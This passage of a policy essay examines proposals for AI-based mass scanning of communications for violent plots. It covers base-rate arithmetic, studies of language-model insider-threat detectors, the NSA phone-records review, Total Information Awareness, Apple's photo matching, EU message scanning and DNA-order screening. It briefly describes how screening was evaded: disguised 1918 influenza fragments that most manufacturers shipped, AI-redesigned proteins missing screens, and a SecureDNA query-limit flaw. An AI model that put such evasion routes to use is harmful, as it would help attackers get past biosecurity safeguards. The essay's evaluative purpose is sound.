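A sealed system could avoid one problem with the police search in *Chatrie*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson complained that the warrant let officers choose whose data to examine more closely but gave them no criteria for choosing. They first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. With a sealed system, a judge could approve a fixed rule for the machine in advance, so officers would have no list to choose from.

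### Bulk interception in European law

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered bulk interception, in which an agency gathers large volumes of communications and searches them for items of interest. The court found that the right to private life applies at every stage, from the first interception through automated searching to an analyst reading the results, but that the intrusion becomes more serious as the process goes on. Under this approach, Posner is right that human reading is worse but wrong that machine processing doesn't intrude on privacy.

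The court allowed bulk interception but required safeguards at every stage, including approval by a body independent of the government. It found that the British system fell short because a minister had approved the warrants and the applications didn't have to list the categories of search terms that analysts would use.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply if the government persuades judges that no search took place. In Europe, a government would have to justify the scan, but it wouldn't need grounds to suspect each person. A sealed system with a fixed question and an independent body to approve it might therefore be easier to defend before the European Court of Human Rights than in American courts. But the body would have to approve the model as well as the question, which is much harder than approving a list of search terms.

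### Does being watched change what people do?

People may behave differently if they think a machine is reading their messages. Larry Ellison, who ran the software company Oracle for decades, has presented this as an advantage. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* quotes him as saying that citizens "will be on their best behavior" because of constant recording. The July 2026 essay argues that this would do enormous harm. Same-sex relationships and marijuana use became acceptable in many places partly because people tried them while they were still illegal, and others saw that nothing terrible happened. If AI had caught every offence, the law might never have changed.

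The essay draws on Jon Penney's book *Chilling Effects*, which describes how surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority each make people more likely to censor themselves. These effects are supposed to add up, which is plausible, but the essay gives no measurements, and its examples are systems that punish jaywalking and littering. A system that reported only planned massacres would leave jaywalkers and marijuana smokers alone, as long as its scope stayed that narrow.

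Penney had earlier looked for such an effect in traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. He found that traffic fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency became public. Reading an encyclopedia is lawful, so this is the kind of behaviour that critics worry surveillance will deter. The comparison can't easily show why traffic fell, because interest in the news also rises and falls. Nor do page views show whether a few people stopped reading altogether or many people read a little less.

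The result is even harder to apply to a sealed system. People who read about Snowden learned that a secretive agency had been gathering data under rules they didn't know. Nobody had told them that a machine would ignore everything except a planned attack, or given them a reason to believe it. A better experiment would randomly assign people to three groups, telling one that nobody monitors their messages, another that officials might read them, and the third that a sealed model reports only planned attacks. Researchers could then count how many people in each group looked up sensitive subjects or criticised the government.

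Small effects would be hard to detect. Suppose 10 per cent of unmonitored people would look up a sensitive subject and the sealed system reduced this to 9 per cent. An experiment would need about 13,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. But among 50 million adults, a drop of one percentage point would mean 500,000 fewer people looking up the subject, far more than the number of plotters such a system could plausibly find.

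Self-censorship also depends on what people believe about the system. People who distrust a system could stop speaking freely even if it leaks nothing, and an abusive system won't deter anyone if nobody knows about it. Measuring self-censorship can therefore show whether people trust a system enough to speak freely, but not whether it respects their privacy.

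## How many innocent people would be flagged, and how many plotters missed?

A sealed machine that reads everyone's messages can still harm the innocent people it flags, and it doesn't protect the public from the plotters it misses. The size of each group depends on the system's accuracy and on the base rate, the share of the monitored population that is plotting. When plotters are rare enough, even a very accurate system flags mostly innocent people.

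### The calculation

Suppose that 3,000 of a country's 300 million people are plotting, a base rate of 1 in 100,000, and that a system flags 99 per cent of plotters and 0.1 per cent of innocent people. Both flagging rates are rather generous assumptions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 2,970 | 30 |
| Innocent people | 299,997 | 299,697,003 |

The system flags about 303,000 people, and only about 1 per cent of them are plotters. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of plotters it detects and *f* the share of innocent people it flags, then

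share of flags that are right = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

For half the flags to be right, the system would have to flag as many plotters as innocent people. It could then wrongly flag only 2,970 of almost 300 million people, or about 1 in 100,000. Catching the last 30 plotters would hardly help, because it wouldn't reduce the number of innocent people flagged.

Nobody knows how many plotters there are. If Bostrom's guess of one person in a million were exactly right, 300 people in the country would be willing to destroy civilisation. Even if all 300 were plotting, only about 0.1 per cent of flags would be correct.

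It also matters whether the false positive rate is per person or per message. Someone who sends 10,000 messages a year gives the system 10,000 chances to make a mistake. To keep that person's yearly risk of being wrongly flagged at 0.1 per cent, the system could wrongly flag only about one message in ten million, assuming its mistakes are independent.

The same system would be right much more often when it flagged someone in a small group where plotters were more common. If it monitored 10,000 senior officials, officers and AI executives, ten of whom were planning a coup, it would flag about ten plotters and ten innocent people, so about half its flags would be right. The number of plotters is hypothetical, but the comparison adds to the case for examining powerful institutions first.

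### Adding a second check

One remedy is to run a second check on everyone the system flags. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it still flags about 2,940 of the 2,970 plotters but only 300 of the 300,000 innocent people. About 91 per cent of the remaining flags are right. The number of missed plotters doubles from 30 to 60, which seems a small drawback.

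The assumption that the two checks make independent errors is probably wrong. If one model mistakes a novelist's notes about a bombing for a real plot, another probably will too, because both are given the same notes and were probably trained on much of the same text. The table shows the results if the second check still keeps 99 per cent of the plotters but repeats more of the first check's false positives.

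| Share of false positives repeated | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 300 | 91% |
| 1% | 3,000 | 49% |
| 10% | 30,000 | 9% |
| 50% | 150,000 | 2% |

If two models share even one in ten of their mistakes, most of the benefit of using both disappears. They can also miss the same plotters. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested ten models on records from a simulated company, using a rule that a case needed two separate warning signs to go further. Cases of careless employees who left only one kind of trace did not go further, whichever model applied the rule.

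A second check is more useful if it relies on different evidence, such as purchases instead of messages. But then the system has to look at the purchases of about 300,000 innocent people, so the extra accuracy further reduces their privacy.

A person eventually has to review the flagged files. If reading each file takes an hour, about 170 analysts could get through 303,000 in a year. A large state could easily employ that many, but almost all the people whose private lives they read about would be innocent. If each case takes a week to investigate, the work would require nearly 7,000 investigators. A serious case can take far more work. In 2009, more than 100 agents from the FBI's Denver office investigated Najibullah Zazi, who was planning to bomb the New York subway.

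A correct flag is also useless if nobody follows it up properly. On September 11, 2001, an airline screening program flagged ten of the 19 hijackers. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Disrupt Terrorist Operations* recounts that the only result was that staff didn't load the men's luggage until they had boarded. The hijackers intended to fly, but the program was designed to find people who might leave a bomb on a plane and stay behind.

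### Are plots too rare to learn from?

Jonas and Harper argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that better software wouldn't solve this problem. Jonas was an engineer at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, an American think tank. They approved of tracing links from a known suspect but opposed searching everyone's records for patterns that might predict terrorism.

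A shop can learn what its customers are like from thousands of past customers, and a bank can learn from many thousands of frauds a year. Even so, more than 90 per cent of the people marketers target don't buy anything. This hardly matters when a mistake costs a dollar, but it would matter a lot if each mistake started a terrorism investigation. Major terrorist attacks happened only once or twice every few years, and each differed from the last, so there was no reliable pattern to learn. Looking for unusual behaviour would be no better, because plenty of innocent people are unusual and terrorists can try to act normally. Even with 99 per cent accuracy, a search of 300 million people would wrongly flag about three million.

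Jonas and Harper's main example was Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint. After the September 11 attacks he searched American records, partly by ethnicity and religion, for people who might have ties to terrorists, and eventually produced a list of 1,200 people, five of whom were hijackers. Jonas and Harper count this as a failure because more than 99 per cent of the names were wrong.

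That objection seems a little unfair. Five in 1,200 is about 66,000 times the proportion of hijackers in the whole population, and the FBI could have looked into 1,200 people. The stronger objection, which Jonas and Harper also make, is that Asher built his list after the attack, when he knew who had carried it out and how. Even then he missed 14 of the 19 hijackers, and he built the list by treating Muslims as suspects.

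Jonas and Harper thought the FBI should have followed the leads it already had. In August 2001 it learned that two men linked to al-Qaeda might be in the country. It gave the search for one of them to a single agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The other had been listed in the San Diego phone book under his own name. This is a good argument for following leads, but leads can't reveal a group with no connection to any known suspect.

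A committee of the US National Research Council also rejected scanning the general population for terrorists, judging that "it is not possible" to find their digital tracks automatically (quoted in Reason, 2009). Taipale (2007), however, told the US Senate that counterterrorism needed predictive tools, and that safeguards such as tamper-proof audits could let familiar kinds of oversight work. Audits can expose improper searches, but they don't improve the accuracy of searches that follow the rules.

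### What language models change

Language models weaken one part of this argument, because they can work from a written description of what to look for and don't need thousands of past plots to learn from. Lowrance and Pfaff say terrorist operations often go through similar stages, though the details differ. They list common signs such as fundraising, buying supplies, testing security and rehearsing. A model might connect several weak signs that older software would have missed. It could also recognise an innocent explanation, such as a theatre company buying fake weapons for a play.

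But innocent people also raise money and buy supplies, and a model can't change the base rate. Researchers have to measure whether it can get false positives down to 1 in 100,000, and the tests from 2025 and 2026 are far from measuring this.

Some of the most detailed tests concern insider threats, such as employees who steal their employer's data. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) describes a system that arranges each employee's logins, emails, file use and web visits in order. One model describes the warning signs in each group of ten events, and another decides whether a series of these descriptions looks malicious. Neither model was trained on labelled attacks. An earlier AI system had caught every attack in their tests but raised too many false alarms to be practical. The new system raised the F1 score, which combines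 the share of threats found with the share of alarms that are right, by 11.4 percentage points on simulated office records.

The researchers tested it on a sample in which 46 per cent of the groups of events were malicious. They acknowledge that the measured precision (the share of alarms that are right) therefore doesn't reflect the real base rate. On that sample, a system that caught 90 per cent of the malicious groups and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the harmless ones would be right in 88 per cent of its alarms. With the same error rates per person, it would flag 2,700 plotters and 30 million innocent people in the imaginary country.

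The harmless events also came from the records of the 99 malicious employees, at times when they were behaving normally. The simulated organisation had about 1,900 other employees, and the test didn't measure how often the system would have flagged them. Alghamdi and colleagues used fairly small models, so stronger ones might well do better, but testing them on the same sample would still leave out the other employees.

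Flynt's simulated company was closer to a realistic search. Over 51 days it produced 2,904 records, of which 106 were signs of a threat. Those 106 came from three employees, one careless, one resentful and one stealing data. Models with equally accurate final verdicts differed about a hundredfold in how often they raised false alarms during the initial sorting, so an accuracy score alone could hide a very large burden on innocent people.

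In one scenario, an attacker tricked an employee over the phone and then logged in to the employee's account. The better models cleared the employee, but the weaker ones noticed the attack and blamed the employee for it. In a search for plotters, a mistake like that could send the police after someone the plotters had used.

*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) describes a test with a more realistic mix, in which threats made up 1 per cent of artificial log entries. This is still a thousand times the base rate in the imaginary country. If a system caught 99 per cent of threats and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless cases, about 91 per cent of its alarms would be correct at the test's base rate, compared with about 1 per cent at the country's.

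Violent intent in ordinary messages may be harder to judge than a strange login. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* found only a few studies on this in English. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) notes that people often disagree about what counts as violent, and warns that models may misread social context. This disagreement also limits how precisely anyone can measure a model's error rate. If careful readers disagree about one message in 50, their labels can't show that a model wrongly flags only one in 100,000.

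Even with perfect labels, testers would have to check about 300,000 innocent people without a single false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the false positive rate is below 1 in 100,000. To be equally confident that the system detects at least 99 per cent of plotters, they would have to test it on about 300 real plotters and miss none. Researchers can find enough innocent people, but hardly anyone has data on 300 comparable plots to commit mass murder or seize power, so they will have to rely on invented ones. Invented plots may be easier to detect than real ones, because their authors have to decide what a plot looks like.

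### What bulk phone records achieved

Real programmes could provide better evidence, but governments usually keep the results secret. When the Senate asked whether data mining had prevented attacks, Harper (2007) replied that secrecy made it hard to know which programmes used it, let alone whether it worked.

One programme did receive a thorough outside review. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, though not what they said. Analysts could start with a number they had reason to link to terrorism and follow its contacts up to three calls away. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with access to classified files, examined what the programme had achieved and published the results in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014).

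The government had listed 54 counterterrorism successes for its surveillance programmes, 12 of which involved these phone records. In five of the 12, the records suggested that a foreign plot or suspect had no American connection. In the other seven, they added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots, which the FBI had nearly always obtained in other ways. The Oversight Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome, and none in which it directly helped to uncover an unknown plot.

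The best case was that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man whose number the NSA linked to a phone in Somalia. He was sending money to the terrorist group al-Shabaab, but he wasn't planning an attack, and the FBI had investigated him before. In Zazi's case, the NSA discovered the plot by reading emails to an al-Qaeda courier it was already watching. The bulk phone records only supplied a number for an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

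The White House rejected the finding that the programme was illegal. According to The Hill's *White House rejects privacy board findings*, a White House spokesman said President Obama believed that the programme, combined with other intelligence work, had made Americans safer and was "a useful tool".

Two of the five Board members also disagreed with the other three about the programme's value. Rachel Brand weighed the benefits over a longer period and argued that quick access to old records might be critical in the next big plot. Elisebeth Collins Cook thought ruling out false leads and giving investigators peace of mind also had value. Officials had made a similar argument by comparing the programme to fire insurance.

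The insurance argument has some force. If the records would decide a case about once every 20 years, there would be a 70 per cent chance of seeing no such case in seven years. But the same argument could justify almost any programme, however useless. This programme also gave no warning of the attempted bombings of the subway, Times Square or an airliner on Christmas Day.

Brand and other defenders said that collecting everyone's phone records could have helped prevent the September 11 attacks by showing that one of the hijackers was calling a known al-Qaeda house in Yemen from San Diego. The majority replied that the NSA already had the Yemen number, so the government could have asked phone companies who was calling it instead. That seems right, although asking each company might have taken longer.

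The review shows that a government's list of successes may prove little until somebody checks what would have happened without the programme. It doesn't show that an AI model would fail, because a model could read conversations and look for unknown groups. Under this programme, the NSA started with suspicious phone numbers and had no access to what people said.

### How plotters respond

Congress later replaced the programme with a narrower one that left the records with the phone companies. The new programme produced 15 intelligence reports between 2015 and 2019, only two of which gave the FBI unique information. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, writes that the FBI vetted someone after one of these two reports but took no further action, and that the other led to a new foreign intelligence investigation.

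In a statement, two later members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze, attributed part of this poor result to terrorists' increasing use of chat applications and encrypted messages, which the programme didn't cover. Much of the rest of the world was also moving away from ordinary calls, so surveillance may not have been the terrorists' only reason for switching. But a plotter who knows about a monitoring system has an incentive to avoid it, by using another channel or by meeting in person and writing nothing down.

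Detection rates measured on past cases will probably overstate how well a new system will work. The plotters in those cases didn't know about the system, and researchers can study only plots that somebody discovered or that ended in an attack. The most careful plotters are likely to be missing, a problem that also affects Grimes's estimate of how often secrets leak. Simply changing the test can also lower the results. Flynt reports that existing methods for detecting insider threats scored an average F1 of 0.99 on the field's standard simulated data, but only 0.83 on a newer simulation.

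Suppose half the plotters in the imaginary country move to channels the system can't read. It now catches 1,485 plotters and misses 1,515, but it still flags 300,000 innocent people, who have no reason to hide. Only about 0.5 per cent of its flags are right. The operator might respond by demanding access to more channels, which would expose innocent people to more searches.

Groups are easier to catch than these figures suggest, because one member's mistake can expose everyone. If a system had an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting each of five plotters, it would have a 97 per cent chance of detecting at least one. But the chances are far from independent if the members agree to stay off monitored channels, and a lone plotter has no accomplices who might expose the plot.

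Defenders of monitoring can reply that it hinders even the plotters who avoid it. A group that can't safely use phones, bank payments or AI tools will find it harder to recruit people, buy materials and coordinate an attack. Some groups will give up, and a plot abandoned early may never be counted as a success. Zazi said that he and his associates dropped their plan after learning that the government was watching them. But he was a known suspect under intensive surveillance, so his case is much better evidence for following leads than for reading everyone's messages.

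How much this would hamper plotters depends on how much AI would have helped them. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI gave beginners in the laboratory at most a modest advantage, so a similar group wouldn't have lost much by avoiding the models of mid-2025. A leader planning an AI-enabled coup could lose far more by avoiding AI, because the coup would again need many human accomplices. But monitoring would hamper the leader in this way only if the leader couldn't run a capable model outside the system or order the operator to ignore the monitoring.

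## What happened when earlier programmes searched many people for a narrow target?

The idea of searching everyone's data while keeping innocent people's data hidden is more than twenty years old. The Pentagon planned to search commercial records this way, and Apple planned to search photographs. Email and messaging companies already scan for child abuse in the European Union, with weaker privacy protection, and some makers of synthetic DNA check customers' orders for dangerous sequences.

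### Total Information Awareness

In January 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, opened an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been closely involved in the Iran-Contra affair. Its main project, Total Information Awareness (TIA), was meant to find terrorists through everyday records such as visa applications, car rentals and purchases of chemicals. According to the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), the model was the September 11 hijackers, who had taken flying lessons without caring about take-off or landing and had bought one-way tickets late and in cash. Software that connected these facts in time might have raised the alarm.

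Most of the records were in private databases, which might cover the daily lives of most Americans. Researchers at PARC, a Xerox research centre, therefore started work on a "privacy appliance" that would stand between the analyst and the data, with controls that the government didn't operate. An analyst would send it a question and get back a general answer without names. He would need further permission to see more, and the appliance would keep a record of his searches that nobody could alter. It also had to block sets of questions that could together identify someone, even if each looked harmless. For example, if ten customers have an average balance of $500, and nine of them have an average of $400, the tenth must have $1,400.

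Drexler's security boundary is much the same idea with an AI model inside. The earlier version was only a plan in 2002, and the National Research Council found large gaps in it. The researchers gave few details of how they would blur the data, and answers that are safe to release from two separate databases may not be safe once somebody combines them. Blurring also offered no protection from an analyst who had permission to see the linked files.

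The privacy technology was also due much later than the search technology. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) schedules the first prototype of the search system for the end of 2002 and software to detect privacy violations for the summer of 2006. Salon (2003) reported that the Defense Department was about to grant $1 million for the privacy appliance, while TIA was due to receive almost $54 million over three years.

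DARPA told Congress that its tests used only lawfully obtained foreign intelligence and invented data. But Americans had to trust that their own records would be protected in future, and the project's name and director made that harder. In May 2003 DARPA changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the name, because the old one had made people think the project would compile dossiers on citizens. That summer, senators publicised another of the office's projects, a market in which traders could have bet on events such as assassinations, and Poindexter resigned. Congress cut off TIA's funding in the autumn.

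The ban made an exception for tools for "processing, analysis, and collaboration", which a classified annex to the law funded. Agencies could use these tools only in military operations abroad or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who weren't US citizens. The National Research Council cites documents, which the *National Journal* obtained in 2006, showing that much of the research had moved to a group that builds technology mainly for the National Security Agency. Key projects had new names but kept their funding, often under the same contracts. For example, Genoa II, software meant to help people and machines analyse threats together, became Topsail.

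This is good evidence that the research continued, but not that anybody ran the complete system on Americans' records. PARC's work on the privacy appliance ended with the funding. Congress therefore stopped the public programme and its main safeguard but let much of the search technology develop in secret. An official advisory committee proposed a different remedy in 2004. According to EPIC, an American privacy group, the committee wanted agencies to get permission from a special federal court before mining data that identified Americans.

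### Apple's photo matching

Apple's plan of August 2021 had a much narrower target and much better cryptography. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, an iPhone would compare it with a list of known child abuse images. The comparison would use a NeuralHash, a short fingerprint designed to stay the same if somebody resizes or compresses the picture. Apple used a form of private set intersection, so the phone couldn't read the list or learn whether a photo had matched.

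Apple couldn't act on a single match either. The phone would send each photo with an encrypted package containing one piece of a key, and Apple would need the pieces from 30 matching photos to open any of the packages. To see how this works with a threshold of two, suppose the key is 7, and the phone hides it as the height where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. The first match gives Apple one point on the line, (1, 11). Lines through that point can cross the axis at any height, so Apple learns nothing about the key. The second match gives it (2, 15), and the only line through both points crosses the axis at 7. For a threshold of 30, the phone uses a curve that takes 30 points to determine. Once Apple had enough matches, an employee would look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos before reporting anyone.

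Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was below one in a trillion per year. In its tests, about 100 million innocent photos produced three false matches, and to be safe it assumed a rate about 30 times worse, one in a million. At that rate, about one in a hundred people with 10,000 photos would have at least one false match, so a system without a threshold would have flagged many innocent people. With a threshold of 30 matches, an account would need more than five million photos before its risk reached one in a trillion, if errors are independent.

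The errors might not be independent, since people take many similar pictures of the same thing. Somebody could also cause errors deliberately. Within weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and made unrelated images with identical fingerprints. Apple replied that a check on its servers, using a second, secret fingerprint, would catch such forgeries. That was a reasonable answer to accidental and forged matches, but the most serious objection didn't depend on the error rate.

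In October 2021, fourteen security researchers, including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Ronald Rivest, argued in *Bugs in Our Pockets* that scanning on people's own devices amounts to bulk interception, even if it is automated and spread across millions of phones. The software matches pictures against a list of fingerprints without identifying what they depict, so if a government had pictures that circulate among dissidents added to the list, the phones would find those just as well. The researchers wrote that only policy limited the search to abuse images, and that a software update could extend it to text or voice. Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer at Princeton had built a similar system and also warned that governments could repurpose it.

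Apple said it would refuse such demands. It would use only fingerprints that child protection organisations in at least two countries had each supplied, and it would put the same list on every iPhone worldwide. These measures would have made secret misuse harder than critics sometimes implied, because a government would have had to corrupt two organisations and then get past Apple's reviewers. But a government with enough power over Apple could openly pass a law that set a different list and lowered the threshold to one match.

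Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, when it also announced optional end-to-end encryption for photos in iCloud. In 2023 it told a child safety group that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance, much as its critics had argued. Apple can't check photos that it can't read, and victims of abuse have criticised it for dropping the plan. It kept its Communication Safety feature, which warns children about nude pictures. When European governments agreed on their own scanning proposal in 2025, Tsai (2025) wondered in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* whether that feature would be enough or Apple would have to scan more aggressively.

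### Message scanning in the European Union

Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies were already scanning unencrypted messages on their own servers when, in December 2020, a change in EU law brought their services under rules on confidential communications. A temporary exemption in 2021 allowed them to continue. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law, which critics call "Chat Control", that would also have covered encrypted messages by checking them on users' devices. Rudl (2026) writes in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that Parliament rejected the checks on encrypted messages, as did the member states after years of talks.

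The temporary exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026 because Parliament and the member states couldn't agree on how to extend it. When Parliament voted again in July, 314 members wanted to reject the governments' text and 276 didn't, but rejection at that stage needed 360 votes, according to Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz*. Parliament added a clause excluding end-to-end encrypted messages, even before the phone encrypts them, which rules out scanning them on the device. Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted Regulation extending the ePrivacy derogation for child sexual abuse detection* dates the governments' final approval to 24 July. The new exemption allows companies to scan until 3 April 2028 but doesn't require them to.

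At the start of December 2026 the permanent law was still under negotiation, and a meeting to settle it was set for 8 December. Parliament wanted to limit searches to known images and particular suspects, with a judge's approval. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reported that at least nine governments wanted to let companies also search for new images and for grooming (adults approaching children for sex). The negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported a leaked proposal from Ireland, which was chairing the governments' side, to remove the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could let scanning on the device back in.

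The best official figures come from the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025). These are the results for 2024:

| Company | Identified in the EU | Reported error | What the error measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,824 items | 0.54% | Automatic matches that human reviewers didn't confirm |
| Meta | 1.5 million items | 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal, out of all items acted on |
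| Yubo | 4,484 cases | 13% | Cases flagged automatically in which moderators took no action |
| Microsoft | Over 5,800 items | None given | Too little data, according to Microsoft |

Meta's error rate looks the best but is probably the least informative, because it leaves out anyone who was wrongly punished and didn't appeal. Users appealed about 76,900 decisions, and Meta reversed 1,800. Google's figure is more informative because people checked what the software had flagged, though it covers only matches with known images. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, was looking for new images and grooming, which are much harder to recognise. None of the companies reported how much abuse its software missed.

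A correct match can also be of no use to the police. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,700 reports in 2024 from the American centre that collects them from the companies, and found that 48 per cent described nothing criminal under German law. Not all of those were software errors, since some material is illegal in the United States but not in Germany. But in each case the police received a report about somebody's private communications. Kosmo notes that the new exemption requires a person to confirm new images and suspected grooming before a company reports them, but doesn't require this for every match with a known image.

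Child protection bodies say the scanning finds children who are being abused now. Before the exemption lapsed, the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles lists of abuse images, thinks that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy, and that abuse is too widespread for the police to look only at individual suspects. A coalition of children's rights advocates wants the permanent law to cover grooming too. The European Commission counted 7,691 reports of grooming concerning the EU in 2022 and 106,069 in 2024, although part of that rise may come from a 2024 American law that obliged companies to report grooming.

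More than 600 scientists opposed untargeted scanning in an open letter in December 2026. According to TechRadar's *Chat Control*, they argued that the software that matches known images is easy to fool and could lead to false accusations. They said nobody can currently build a reliable system for detecting new images and grooming with an error rate below a few per cent. They compared scanning messages before encryption to putting a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes.

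The official figures support the charities on known images. Ten mistakes in 1,834 matches is a low rate, and Google's reviewers caught all ten, although the figures don't include offenders who avoided a match by altering their pictures. The scientists have a much better case on everything else. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the innocent items would produce about 96 million false alarms a year. Yubo's alarms were right far more often than that would suggest, but grooming is presumably much more common on an app full of teenagers than in ordinary email.

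According to Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report*, even the Commission said the available data were insufficient to judge whether the scanning was proportionate. Breyer campaigns against the law, but the quotation is awkward for governments that want to make the exemption permanent. The police may well have rescued children because of these reports, but the companies' figures don't show how many, or how many the police would have found by other means.

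The European exemption would be a poor model for a search for plots, because a language model that looks for plots has to deduce the substance of what people write. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), lawmakers wrote that the scanning technology shouldn't be able to do this.

### Screening DNA orders

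A biologist who needs a piece of DNA usually types its sequence into a website and gets the molecule by post. Somebody trying to build a dangerous virus could do the same. Turning DNA into a working virus takes much more work, as the beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues found, but suppliers could stop some attackers early by refusing to make the DNA.

Many DNA manufacturers compare orders with a list of hazardous sequences. Both the orders and the list need protection, because customers don't want outsiders to see a sequence that may be worth a patent, and publishing the full list could give an attacker ideas. SecureDNA, a non-profit foundation in Switzerland, offers manufacturers a free system that protects both. Carsten Baum, Jens Berlips, Walther Chen and colleagues described it in 2024 in *A System Capable of Verifiably and Privately Screening Global DNA Synthesis*.

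The manufacturer's computer cuts the order into short overlapping fragments, turns each into a number, and hides the number before sending it. In the toy cipher from the bank search, if a fragment's number is 2, the computer raises it to a random power, say 3, and sends the result, 8. A group of key servers apply their secret key, 5, and send back 16. The manufacturer's computer then removes its random power, which leaves 9. The hazard list stores each dangerous fragment only in encrypted form, under the servers' key, so if fragment 2 is dangerous, the list contains a 9. The servers receive only a randomised number, the manufacturer never sees the list, and no single server has the whole key.

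If there is a match, the manufacturer can ask whether the customer has permission to work with the organism. Laboratories that have permission can get a certificate in advance.

The system looks for exact matches, which keeps false alarms low. The shortest fragments it checks are 30 letters long. DNA has four letters, so there are about a billion billion possible fragments of that length, and a random one would almost never be on the list. But real organisms share many genes, so the curators remove fragments that also occur in harmless sequences. To catch an attacker who changes a few letters, they add variants they predict would still work.

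Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA made by manufacturers in the United States, Europe and China. Testing it on ordinary orders is a good way to find out how often it would bother honest customers, but gives very little evidence of whether it would stop an attacker. In a separate test in 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere used AI to redesign dangerous proteins, and several DNA screening programs missed many of the new versions. After an update, the programs caught about 97 per cent of those most likely to work. The test was done on computers, and nobody made the proteins.

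The cryptography has needed repairs too. Alan Sherman and colleagues reported in 2025 that SecureDNA's servers didn't properly check who was contacting them. In some circumstances, an attacker could have got round the query limit, which is meant to stop people from discovering the hazard list by trying one virus after another. SecureDNA fixed the flaw in its next version.

Coverage is a bigger weakness than either, because an attacker needs only one manufacturer that screens badly or not at all. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that they had disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with simple tricks and ordered them from 38 manufacturers, 36 of which sent them. Esvelt helped to found SecureDNA, so he had an interest in showing that existing screening was poor, but that interest doesn't explain why 36 manufacturers sent the fragments.

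The law did little to close that gap. In 2024 the White House told scientists with federal funding to buy only from manufacturers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace those rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline and still had no replacement at the start of 2026. An American company spending its own money could still buy from a manufacturer that didn't screen. British guidance was voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, but the proposal would not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopted it.

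### Why did the outcomes differ?

| Programme | Target | Where it searches | Could the operator turn it on dissidents? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Information Awareness | Patterns that might precede an attack | Records of most Americans | Easily | Congress ended it, but much of the research continued |
| Apple | Known abuse images | Every iPhone that uploads photos to iCloud | Yes, by adding other images | Apple withdrew it |
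| European scanning | Known images, sometimes new images and grooming | Servers of companies that choose to scan | Yes, though not for encrypted messages | Temporary permission to 2028 |
| SecureDNA | Known hazardous sequences | DNA manufacturers that choose to use it | Hardly | In use, mostly voluntary |

The quality of the privacy protection doesn't explain these outcomes. Apple's cryptography was far better than anything in the European system, where companies can read every message they scan, yet Apple abandoned its plan and the European scanning continues. A narrow target isn't enough to keep a programme going, because Apple's was about as narrow as SecureDNA's.

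The harm an operator could do by changing the list explains more. A government that took over SecureDNA could abuse it to stop a laboratory it disliked from buying certain genes, but couldn't use it to find out who had attended a rally. Rivest is a good test of this explanation because he helped to write both *Bugs in Our Pockets* and the SecureDNA paper. The systems they discuss both compare private data with a secret list that few outsiders can inspect. His two positions are consistent if the harm that a corrupted list could do matters most.

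The number of checkpoints also matters. DNA screening can be installed at a few dozen manufacturers, which must read each order to make the DNA and so learn little more from screening it. Apple would have had to put its scanner on devices that their owners consider private.

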